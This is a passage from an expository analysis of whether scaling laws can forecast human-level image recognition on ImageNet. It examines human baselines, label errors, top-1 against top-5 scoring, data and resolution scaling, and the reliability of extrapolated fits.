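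The newer records are for narrower tests. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a final layer to ImageNet's categories. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet's own pictures. General-purpose chat models that accept pictures do worse. In the August 2026 tests by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the original label on 72.5% of the pictures, while EVA-02 matched it on 91.3%. (These tests left out pictures that showed none of the 1,000 categories, and accepted either name where two categories mean the same thing.)

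The 2019 projection was much too optimistic as a forecast of what models of a given size would achieve. For a model the size of BASIC-L, with data to match, the two formulas give an error of about 2.6%. The best version of BASIC-L had an error of 8.9%, even with several years of better methods. This doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because nobody has met the projection's conditions. It required 103 million pictures labelled as ImageNet's are, and no such collection exists. Most of the leading models trained first on large outside collections with other kinds of labels, such as JFT-300M with its 300 million pictures, and only then on ImageNet.

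A steady power law with no floor fits this record poorly. Either an exponent that shrank as models and datasets grew or a floor of several percent would explain the shortfall. The record alone isn't enough to distinguish them, because the leading models differ in design, training data and procedure as well as size.

Some papers report accuracies above 95%, but under different rules. The 829-million-parameter network of 2019 had a top-5 accuracy of 98.0%. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) reports about 96% top-1 accuracy from small models, obtained by presenting the test pictures in batches of 16. On average, 92% of the pictures in a batch belonged to one category, and the method combined evidence across neighbouring pictures, which the standard test does not allow. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues) notes that the best models exceed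 95% when scored against revised labels.

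## What counts as human-level recognition

The forecast's first premise is that human-level accuracy on the test is a known number. The 95% in the running example is close to the figure researchers usually quote for people on ImageNet. That figure is one person's accuracy in an experiment that Russakovsky and colleagues ran to put the 2014 contest results in perspective.

### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

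The researchers built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Annotators could choose up to five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know that a suitable category existed. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised.

One annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8% on the same pictures. The other annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 test pictures and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category.

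With 1,500 pictures, the standard error of the 5.1% error rate is nearly 0.6 points, so the 95% interval for this person's accuracy runs from about 93.8% to 96.0%. The 7-point difference between the two annotators suggests that the choice of person and the amount of practice matter much more than sampling error. Confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, made up 37% of the better annotator's mistakes, and overlooked categories made up another 24%. Russakovsky and colleagues expected expertise and practice to reduce both.

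The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error of a trained human, alongside winning contest errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. By this standard, machines passed people more than a decade ago. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports what its authors believed was the first published result to beat the human figure, but warns that a better score on this dataset does not mean machines recognise objects better in general.

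### Why a top-5 score cannot be a top-1 target

Allowing five guesses per image can remove the hardest part of the task, which is telling similar categories apart. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that exactly five of the 1,000 categories are turtles. Anyone who sees a turtle can list all five and be certain of including the correct answer.

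The annotator's 94.9% is a top-5 score, so it can only be compared with a network's top-5 accuracy. By that measure, the 829-million-parameter network of 2019 is about 3 points better, at 98.0%. Using its top-1 accuracy of 86.4% would make it appear more than 8 points worse. If the 95% target in the running example comes from the human experiment, much of the 13-point gap may come from the difference between top-1 and top-5 scoring.

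The experiment gives no top-1 figure for people because it counted a picture as correct if any of the chosen categories matched. A fair one would be hard to obtain anyway, because a picture's original label often reflects the search query that found it, which may not name the most prominent object. For example, Shankar and colleagues show a wedding scene labeled "picket fence" that has a groom and a gown in the foreground.

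The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues lets us estimate how a person with perfect recognition would score. They found that about 57% of the validation pictures show a single category, which matches the original label. Another 31% show several categories, including the one in the original label, and the remaining 12% are mislabelled. Someone who recognised everything and chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label on all of the 57% and at most half of the 31%, for a score of no more than 73%. Choosing the most prominent object would probably do better, but even someone who picked the original label every time it was correct would score only 88%.

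So a top-1 accuracy of 95% on the original labels is probably not a human score, and the model at 82% may already score higher than most people on those labels. Baidu's 2019 projection, which set a target of 5% for top-1 error, has the same problem.

### Counting every correct label

Shankar and colleagues avoided these difficulties by accepting any label that correctly described something in the picture, a measure called multi-label accuracy. Three of the researchers first reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 pictures, and marked each as correct or incorrect. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label.

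Five of the researchers were then the human subjects. The three who had done the review did not look at the pictures for six months, and the other two had never seen them. All five trained on a separate set of pictures, with special drills for dogs, monkeys and other difficult groups, and wrote a guide to 431 categories. Each then labelled 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. The labelling took a median of 36 hours. The best model in the comparison was the 829-million-parameter network.

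| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The five people averaged 95.2% on ImageNet, slightly below the model. They were weakest on animals, and all five mislabelled the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five beat the model. Their accuracy on the newer pictures also stayed within a point of their ImageNet accuracy, while the model's fell by about 6 points. A model can therefore match people on ImageNet's test set and still do much worse than they do on similar pictures from another collection.

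These scores aren't an upper limit for people either, since Shankar and colleagues thought longer training could raise them. With 1,000 pictures from each set, the confidence interval around the best person's 97.3% runs from 96.0% to 98.2%.

Later models reached similar scores. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined a transformer with 3 billion parameters, a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%. A panel of five reviewed all 676 of the model's apparent mistakes and discarded 298 because the prediction was acceptable or unclear, or because the original label was wrong. The title refers to an image of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough", which the model had called "bagel". The review raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%, slightly above the best person's score in 2020. But the panel re-examined only the model's mistakes, and people's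 scores might also have risen if their mistakes had been reviewed in the same way.

The panel classed about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Such mistakes affected less than 1% of the pictures, so they hardly change the model's accuracy, but most people would not make them.

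### Wrong labels and the highest possible score

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have grown as reviewers looked harder. Russakovsky and colleagues noticed wrong labels on about 5 of their 1,500 pictures, or 0.3%, while inspecting mistakes by the annotator and GoogLeNet. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm that compares a model's predicted probabilities with the given labels, and it flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation pictures. They showed each flagged picture to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. By this test, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.8% of the set. This is a lower bound, since nobody checked the pictures the algorithm had not flagged. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set with help from models, and arrived at 12%. The annotators were not experts on animals, so some of their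 corrections may be wrong.

Wrong labels add to the irreducible error only when the mistakes can't be predicted from the pictures or the training data. If 6% of the labels were wrong in this way, a model that recognised every object would score 94%, and a larger model could not score higher.

Many labelling errors, however, follow a pattern that models can learn, because the training labels came from the same process. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example in the category "desktop computer". Most of its pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have their own categories. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

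The results of Volkov and colleagues suggest that models also repeat outright labelling errors. EVA-02 matched the original label on 91.3% of the pictures that contained at least one valid category. Even if every correct answer it gave on properly labelled pictures had matched the original label, those matches would account for only 88.5%. The rest must come from the 4,150 pictures whose labels the annotators had replaced, so EVA-02 gave the rejected label on at least a third of them.

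This is why models can score above the 88% that a perfect viewer would reach. The record of 92.4% shows that the ceiling is at least that high, but not whether it is above 95%.

Learning the labellers' habits can also inflate the measured gain per quadrupling. Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set to see how much of the recent progress was real. They used the predictions of six models to propose labels, asked five crowd workers about each proposal, and dropped the 3,163 pictures left without a label. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models they compared, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. At the lower rate, the 2-point gain in the running example would correspond to about 1 point of better recognition.

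The new labels also provide another kind of human baseline. Beyer and colleagues scored the original labels against the new ones, as they would a model's predictions, and the original labels were correct on 90.02% of the pictures. Two models of the time scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. If human level means the accuracy of the process that produced ImageNet's original labels, models reached it by 2020.

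### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. The pairs of ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared had 85% agreement against an expected 62%, so κ is about 0.6. The published counts for the better annotator and GoogLeNet give 92.1% agreement against an expected 88.8%, so κ is only about 0.3. For the two annotators, κ is about 0.2, but they had only 204 pictures in common.

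In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues showed distorted pictures to people and models, and compared both their accuracy and their mistakes. People's average accuracy was 72.3%, far below their scores on clear photographs. (Pictures altered deliberately to fool a model are a separate test and need their own human score.) The best models had caught up with people on most of the distortions, but still tended to fail on different pictures from the ones people got wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues summarise earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks made very similar mistakes to one another but their consistency with people was only slightly above chance.

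Higher accuracy does not necessarily close this gap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses methods from experimental psychology to test how vision models group the marks in a chart. Models with similar benchmark scores behaved quite differently from one another, and their groupings could differ substantially from people's. The paper advises against using such models as stand-ins for human viewers. An accuracy forecast can't show when a model will be suitable for that purpose.

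### Tests built from questions that people find easy

ImageNet's dog breeds make it a strange test of ordinary human vision. Several benchmarks from 2026 use tasks that people can do without training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, some text-only and some with pictures. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

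The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers any score below 100%. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. A person with 99% accuracy would manage 96%, so a human target for consistency must be scored the same way. Models also fail more often on these questions than on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

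*HumanSightBench* (2026) focuses more on showing that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions, regardless of how models perform, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. The largest measured gap between people and models comes from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 85 questions on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026, the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, answered 9 questions correctly (10.6%).

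At 2 points per quadrupling, closing that gap would require quadrupling the model's size 43 times, making it nearly 10^26 times larger. This estimate means very little because GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, and there is no reason to expect steady gains from that starting point.

### What each target does to the estimate

Depending on the target, a forecaster may find that models passed human level years ago or that they may never reach it.

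| Target | Human score | Model score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5, original labels | 94.9% (one person) | 96.4% (2015) | Already met |
| Accuracy of the original labels, judged by new ones | 90.0% | 90.6% (2020) | Already met |
| Multi-label, average of five people | 95.2% | 95.5% (2019 network) | Already met |
| Multi-label, objects only, best person | 99.1% | 98.0% (2022, after review) | Probably still ahead |
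| Questions for active observers | 96.1% (three people) | 10.6% (July 2026) | Still ahead |
| 95% top-1, original labels | Not measured | 92.4% (2023) | Still ahead, possibly unreachable |

A better-matched target makes the estimate for the model in the running example much smaller. Two real networks give a rough conversion from top-1 to multi-label accuracy. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% top-1 and 84.2% multi-label, and the 829-million-parameter network scores 86.4% and 95.5%, so each additional point of top-1 accuracy corresponds to about 1.1 points of multi-label accuracy. The example model would have a multi-label accuracy of about 90.7% and gain 2.2 points each time its size quadrupled. It would match the least accurate of the five people at about 850 million parameters, their average at 7 billion and the most accurate at 26 billion.

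The last figure is probably too low, because the conversion overestimates accuracy for the strongest models. It gives 99% for the 3-billion-parameter transformer, which scored 96.3% before the panel's review. Even so, all three sizes are less than a hundredth of the 3.3 trillion parameters in the original forecast.

The formula returns 3.3 trillion parameters for 95% top-1 accuracy whether or not that accuracy is possible. The scores of 80% and 82% don't show whether there is a ceiling, so the forecaster has to check the labels to find out.

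## Growing parameters alone or together with data and resolution

The forecast's fourth premise is that only the number of parameters limits accuracy. If too little data or too low a resolution also limits it, each quadrupling of parameters alone will add less than 2 points, and 3.3 trillion parameters will not be enough.

### A law with two variables

Researchers have studied this question most closely in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 of them and fitted the results with the formula

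L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which exists because the next words of a text can't be fully predicted. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for one large collection of web text: E is 1.87, A is 521, B is 1,488, and both exponents are 0.353. The table applies them to a model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens.

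| Parameters | Loss if the data stay at 8 billion tokens | Loss if the data also quadruple each time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.6 billion | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| 6.4 billion | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| 25.6 billion | 2.46 | 2.09 |
| No limit | 2.35 | 1.87 |

With the data fixed, successive quadruplings of the model's parameters lower the loss by 0.19, 0.11 and 0.07. Quadrupling the data each time as well makes the reductions about twice as large. Quadrupling both once lowers the loss as much as quadrupling the parameters alone three times, and it needs a quarter of the computation, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. With 8 billion tokens, the loss can't fall below 2.35 however large the model is, because the data term in the loss depends only on the number of tokens.

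If the training set also grew the last time the 82% model's parameters were quadrupled, quadrupling them again without adding images will add less than 2 points of accuracy.

Image models can also stop improving when their parameters grow but their training data does not. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures without labels or captions. When they used only ImageNet's training pictures, networks with 2 and 3 billion parameters did no better than one with 1 billion. When they used 2 billion pictures from the web, accuracy at answering questions about pictures rose almost steadily with the logarithm of model size, up to 7 billion parameters, while ImageNet accuracy improved only modestly. Even with these web pictures, networks trained to match them with their captions largely stopped improving on the questions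 after 3 billion parameters.

*OReole-FM* (2024) reports a similar pattern for satellite images. Classification improved as the network grew from 87 million to 635 million parameters, but growing it further to 3 billion helped on only one test set. The researchers suspected that models above a billion parameters needed more data. A larger network can also perform worse than a smaller one, as the two early transformers trained only on ImageNet showed, but the two-variable formula does not allow for this.

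### How fast the data should grow

The formula can also show how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a budget C the amount of data must be C/(6N). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) substitutes this into the formula and finds the model size at which the loss is lowest. At that size,

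αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the exponents are equal, the best way to divide the budget makes the size term and the data term equal. Both terms are 0.48 in the first row of the table, so 8 billion tokens is close to the best amount for 400 million parameters. As the budget grows, the best model size and amount of data both rise with its square root, so their ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had also found diminishing returns when either model size or data stayed fixed. Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues, they concluded that most of any extra computation should go into size. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is computation. With 10,000 times more computation, the best model would therefore be about 830 times larger and use 12 times the data.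 Under Hoffmann and colleagues' result, both would grow by a factor of 100.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate gradually during training, and the final loss is best when the rate reaches its minimum near the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of the amount of data. Losses measured partway through a long run made training on less data look less effective than it was. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

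To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same amount of computation, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A forecaster who compared the two by size alone would calculate that quadrupling the parameters lowers the score by 7.6 points.

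The rule of equal growth has held up better than the original constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published formula fit it poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later work has reproduced the rule, but that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want low running costs train a small model for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

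A formula that includes both parameters and data can still forecast poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted such a formula to the smaller training runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computation grew. A joint law for driving video in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) did better. The loss of a 9-billion-parameter model came within 3.6% of the prediction, although the model was eight times larger than any used in the fit.

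### From a billion years of video to 2.3

Two estimates by one researcher are the clearest example in image recognition of how much this premise matters. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, asked how much everyday video a network would need to learn from to match people on ImageNet. The training set contained 1,301 hours of video, about half of it from films and most of the rest from head-mounted cameras.

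Orhan used two self-supervised methods, which don't need labels. In temporal classification, the network learns to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from. In DINO, it learns to produce matching outputs for differently altered copies of the same frame. Orhan trained networks on all the video and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it. He then gave each network 13 labelled pictures per category, as many as the human annotators had been shown, and tested it on ImageNet. He set human level at 90% top-5 accuracy, a round figure between the two annotators' scores.

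With all 1,301 hours, the networks averaged 42.6% and 43.7%. Orhan plotted the scores against the logarithm of the hours of video and extended a straight line through them until it reached 90%. The table gives the resulting estimates in years of video, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Labelled pictures used | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet's | 0.9 million (0.2 to 6.7 million) | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
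| 2% | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 2.3 million (0.1 to 200 million) |
| All, but training only a final layer | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 1,000 (46.5 to 300,000) |

DINO's estimate in the first row is over a thousand times larger than temporal classification's, even though DINO had the higher average score at every amount of video. Its lead was widest with the least video, so its line was flatter, rising about 4.6 points with each tenfold increase in video, compared with 7.0 for temporal classification. Orhan regarded the first two rows as the fair comparisons with people, and warned that the straight line would almost certainly fail as accuracy approached human level.

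These networks had only 25 million and 88 million parameters, and all the pictures were 224×224 pixels. In the 2023 paper *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan varied model size and resolution as well as the amount of video. The paper used four transformers, with 22, 87, 304 and 633 million parameters, plus two versions of the largest for pictures of 448×448 and 476×476 pixels. Orhan trained all six designs on 13 sets of video, ranging from half an hour to 4,971 hours, which made 78 models. Each was trained as a masked autoencoder, which is given a fifth of a picture's patches and learns to fill in the rest.

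The fitted formula multiplies three terms, one each for hours of video n, parameters d and pixels r:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Because the terms multiply, growth in one increases the gain from growth in the others. A larger model gains more from extra video than a small one does, and high resolution increases both effects. Orhan again tested a strict condition, with 13 labelled pictures per category, and a permissive one, with 2% of ImageNet's training pictures. The permissive condition allows for people having already learned the names of many objects before the experiment.

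| Case | Video | Parameters | Resolution | Top-5, strict | Top-5, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 0.6 years | 633 million | 476×476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| All three doubled (projected) | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672×672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| All three quadrupled (projected) | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952×952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Quadrupling model size, data and resolution together once takes the permissive projection past 90%, while the strict one remains 6.5 points short. But when Orhan used the same experiments to project the effect of adding only video, with the smallest model and lowest resolution, he again estimated that it would take between 1 million and 100 million years of video.

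Orhan also made projections for distorted pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy images, on which people average 72.3%. The largest trained model scored 28.0% in the strict condition and 39.0% in the permissive one. With 25 times as many parameters, as much video and as many pixels per picture (15.8 billion parameters, 14.2 years of video and 2380×2380 pixels), the projected scores are 45.0% and 70.6%. Orhan counted the permissive score as human level, though it is slightly below the human average.

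### How well the fit supports the projection

The experiments covered a 10,000-fold range of video, a 29-fold range of model sizes and about a 4.5-fold range of pixels. A fourfold increase is small compared with the range of video tested, but almost as large as the entire range of pixels. The resolution trend also depends on little more than two distinct settings, because 448×448 and 476×476 differ by only 13% in pixel count. Only the largest model was trained at the higher setting.

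The formula has no ceiling at 100%, and it curves upward when all three inputs grow together. Because it multiplies three rising terms, each doubling adds at least as much accuracy as the one before. The second doubling in the permissive condition adds 10.5 points, so a third would take top-5 accuracy to at least 104%. The projections for distorted pictures also accelerate. In the permissive condition, the first fivefold increase adds 13.7 points to the measured score and the second adds 17.9.

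If real accuracy starts to flatten well below 90%, the 2.5-billion-parameter model will miss the target.

An appendix reports broadly consistent results from two alternative formulas. One raises each logarithm to a power before multiplying, and the other takes a weighted sum of the logarithms and their products. Both include the original formula as a special case and neither has a ceiling, so their agreement is weak evidence about accuracy near 100%.

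### Later models near the projected scale

Nobody appears to have tested the projection by training such a model on 20,000 hours of human-like video at 952×952 pixels and measuring its ImageNet accuracy. The closest follow-up, *HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024), kept the 633-million-parameter size and the 4,971 hours of video but trained on short clips instead of single frames. At 448×448 pixels and with 2% of the labels, top-5 accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.3%. That is more than half the gain projected from doubling the model, the video and the pixels together. Other training settings also differed slightly, so Orhan did not confidently attribute the improvement to the clips.

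Video recorded from a young child's viewpoint is still scarce. The largest collection, used in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), has 863 hours. First-person video recorded by adults has passed the projected amount. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 16 billion and 64 billion parameters on up to 30,000 hours of it. Their models predict the next frames of a video from a person's movements, so the results do not test recognition. The score measures how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlap the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

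For each model size, Dong and colleagues estimated the score the model would approach as the amount of video grew. For the smaller model, this limit was about 0.80 for hands but only 0.565 for the objects being handled. Quadrupling the parameters hardly changed the limit for hands and raised the limit for objects by 0.034. The remaining gap between objects and hands was 0.205, so closing it at that rate would take about six more quadruplings, or roughly 260 trillion parameters.

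This is the same calculation as in the running example, except that the gain is the difference between two limits for growing data. This is an important improvement because a shortage of video should not have held the gain down. Dong and colleagues still called the estimate a lower bound, since it assumes that the gain per quadrupling does not shrink.

Much larger video collections exist, but they are less like a person's experience. According to *The TIME Machine* (2026), the video model V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 100 years of video. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy on three action-recognition tests by only 0.7 points. The 2021 networks had gained several points from each tenfold increase, but they started from much lower scores and took a different test.

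### Resolution and data in place of parameters

If higher resolution or more data can substitute for size, a forecast that scales up only the parameter count will overstate the model size needed. Orhan's image-trained models show that higher resolution can substitute for size. Raising it from 224×224 to 448×448 pixels increased top-5 accuracy from 66.5% to 71.0%, with the same 633-million-parameter design and the same video.

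Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* They enlarged a 224×224-pixel picture to 448×448, cut it into four pieces of the original size, and ran the same network on each piece and on the original picture. They then combined the results. Enlarging a picture adds no new detail, so any improvement came from processing it more thoroughly.

In six of nine comparisons, the smallest network run at several scales matched or beat larger networks that used about the same computation. On ImageNet, one family's base model scored 80.3% and its large model, about three and a half times the size, scored 81.6%. Running the base model at two scales raised its score to 81.1%. Training it that way from the start raised its score to 82.4%, higher than the large model's, without adding parameters.

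In another model family, extra scales only partly made up for smaller size, raising the base model from 77.6% to 80.4% while the large one scored 81.9%. Shi and colleagues looked at the pictures on which size helped and extra scales didn't. Some showed familiar objects in rare forms, such as a sculpture of a television, and only the gains on these are evidence of better recognition. Others had more than one defensible label, and the large model had apparently memorised which one ImageNet used.

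Higher resolution does not always raise ImageNet accuracy, even when it improves performance on other tasks, so a forecast based only on ImageNet can miss its benefit. Fan and colleagues adapted their 7-billion-parameter network to larger images, and its ImageNet accuracy was 86.5% at 224 pixels, 86.3% at 378 and 86.4% at 518. Over the same range, its average score on questions about images rose from 55.2% to 59.9%, with large gains on reading text and charts.

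The same comparison includes SigLIP, a network of about 400 million parameters that also scored 86.5% on ImageNet at 224 pixels. SigLIP was over 17 times smaller than the other network, a difference of about two quadruplings, but it had processed 45 billion training examples, compared with 8 billion for the larger network, and had learned from captions as well as pictures.

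## How far a fitted trend can be carried

The forecast in the running example uses two models, one four times the size of the other, and extends 6.5 quadruplings beyond the larger one. Dividing the number of quadruplings projected by the number observed gives a ratio for comparing forecasts, which is 6.5 in this example.

The ratio of the projected range to the measured range determines how much extrapolation magnifies noise. The standard error of the 2-point gain is about 0.17 points when both models take the same test. Projecting from one measured quadrupling of model size over 6.5 more raises that error to 1.1 points. If the two models were instead four quadruplings apart and the forecaster projected two more, the error would be less than 0.1 points. The ratio does not account for a curve that bends, although measuring a wide range of sizes gives the forecaster a better chance of noticing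 a bend.

The image projections discussed so far vary widely on this measure. In Baidu's experiments, error followed a power law over a 32-fold range of training data, or 2.5 quadruplings. Reaching the 5% target would take another 3.5 quadruplings, so the ratio was 1.4. Orhan's 2021 estimates extended a thousandfold range of video by another 11 to 17 quadruplings, a ratio between 2.3 and 3.3. The 2023 projection was based on models spanning a 29-fold range of sizes and extended only to four times the size of the largest, so its ratio for model size was 0.4.

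### Forecasts that came close

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld et al. (2019) report one of the most direct tests in image recognition. They varied the width of a ResNet-50 to make models of seven sizes. The largest had 25.5 million parameters, and each smaller model was nominally a quarter the size of the one before. They trained each size on seven amounts of ImageNet data, from 1/64 of the images to all of them. Their formula resembles the one for language models in the previous section, but it also levels off at the error of random guessing when the model or the dataset is very small.

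They then fitted the formula to the five smallest model sizes and four smallest amounts of data, and used it to predict the error of the larger combinations. The predictions had an average relative error of 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a model that mislabels 24% of the pictures, a relative error of 4.5% is about one percentage point. The fit covered four quadruplings of model size, and the predictions extended two more, half as many. An error of one point is small for a prediction of accuracy, but in the running example it is enough to double or halve the estimate of the required size.

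The method failed when the fitted models were still close to random guessing, as they were on smaller datasets of aircraft, textures and human actions. Accuracy had barely begun to rise, so the measurements contained little information about how fast it would rise later.

Even the ImageNet fit is a poor guide to human-level accuracy. The constants that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to all their ImageNet results imply an irreducible error between 19% and 20%, which would cap accuracy at about 81% for a network of any size. The larger ResNet that Wightman and colleagues later trained with a better procedure reached 82.0%. The formula predicted the next two quadruplings well, but its limit applied only to one family of networks trained in one way.

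The best-known forecast from small models is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after it began training its language model GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the final loss with a power law plus a constant, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and trained all the models with the same methods. It did not publish their sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio in parameters. If parameters and data grew by the same factor, 10,000 times the computation would mean about 100 times the parameters, or 3.3 quadruplings.

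More is public about Delphi, a family of language models from 2026. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, and it was correct to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion parameters, and its training used 300 times the computation behind the forecast. The family's smallest computing budget was 3 × 10^18 operations. If the fit started there, it covered about 3.4 quadruplings of computation and projected 4.1 more, for a ratio of 1.2. (The ratio would be the same for parameters as long as parameters and data grew in fixed proportion.)

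Very small language models can be used to forecast the loss of a larger one. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes laws fitted to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters that predicted the loss of a model with 268 million, about 8 times the size of the largest fitted model. This required extensive tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were too noisy to fit. The law appeared with 64 combinations but was accurate only with 256.

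Tuning mattered so much because the small models were more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If this also holds for image models, a forecaster who tries only a few settings at each size will probably leave the smaller model further below its best score. The measured gain per quadrupling would then be too large.

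### Why the best fit can be a poor forecast

In the successful cases, the researchers checked their predictions on models they had left out of the fit. A close match to the points used in the fit is much weaker evidence. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, by Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai at Google, demonstrates this with a 110-million-parameter transformer. They trained it on subsets of JFT-300M and measured its error on ImageNet, given ten labelled pictures per category to learn from. They fitted power laws with a floor to the results for up to 500 million training examples, then compared the predictions with results for 1 to 2 billion.

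Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly overlapped on the points used for fitting. The curve with an exponent of −0.24 fit those points most closely, but the one with an exponent of −0.40 best predicted the later results.

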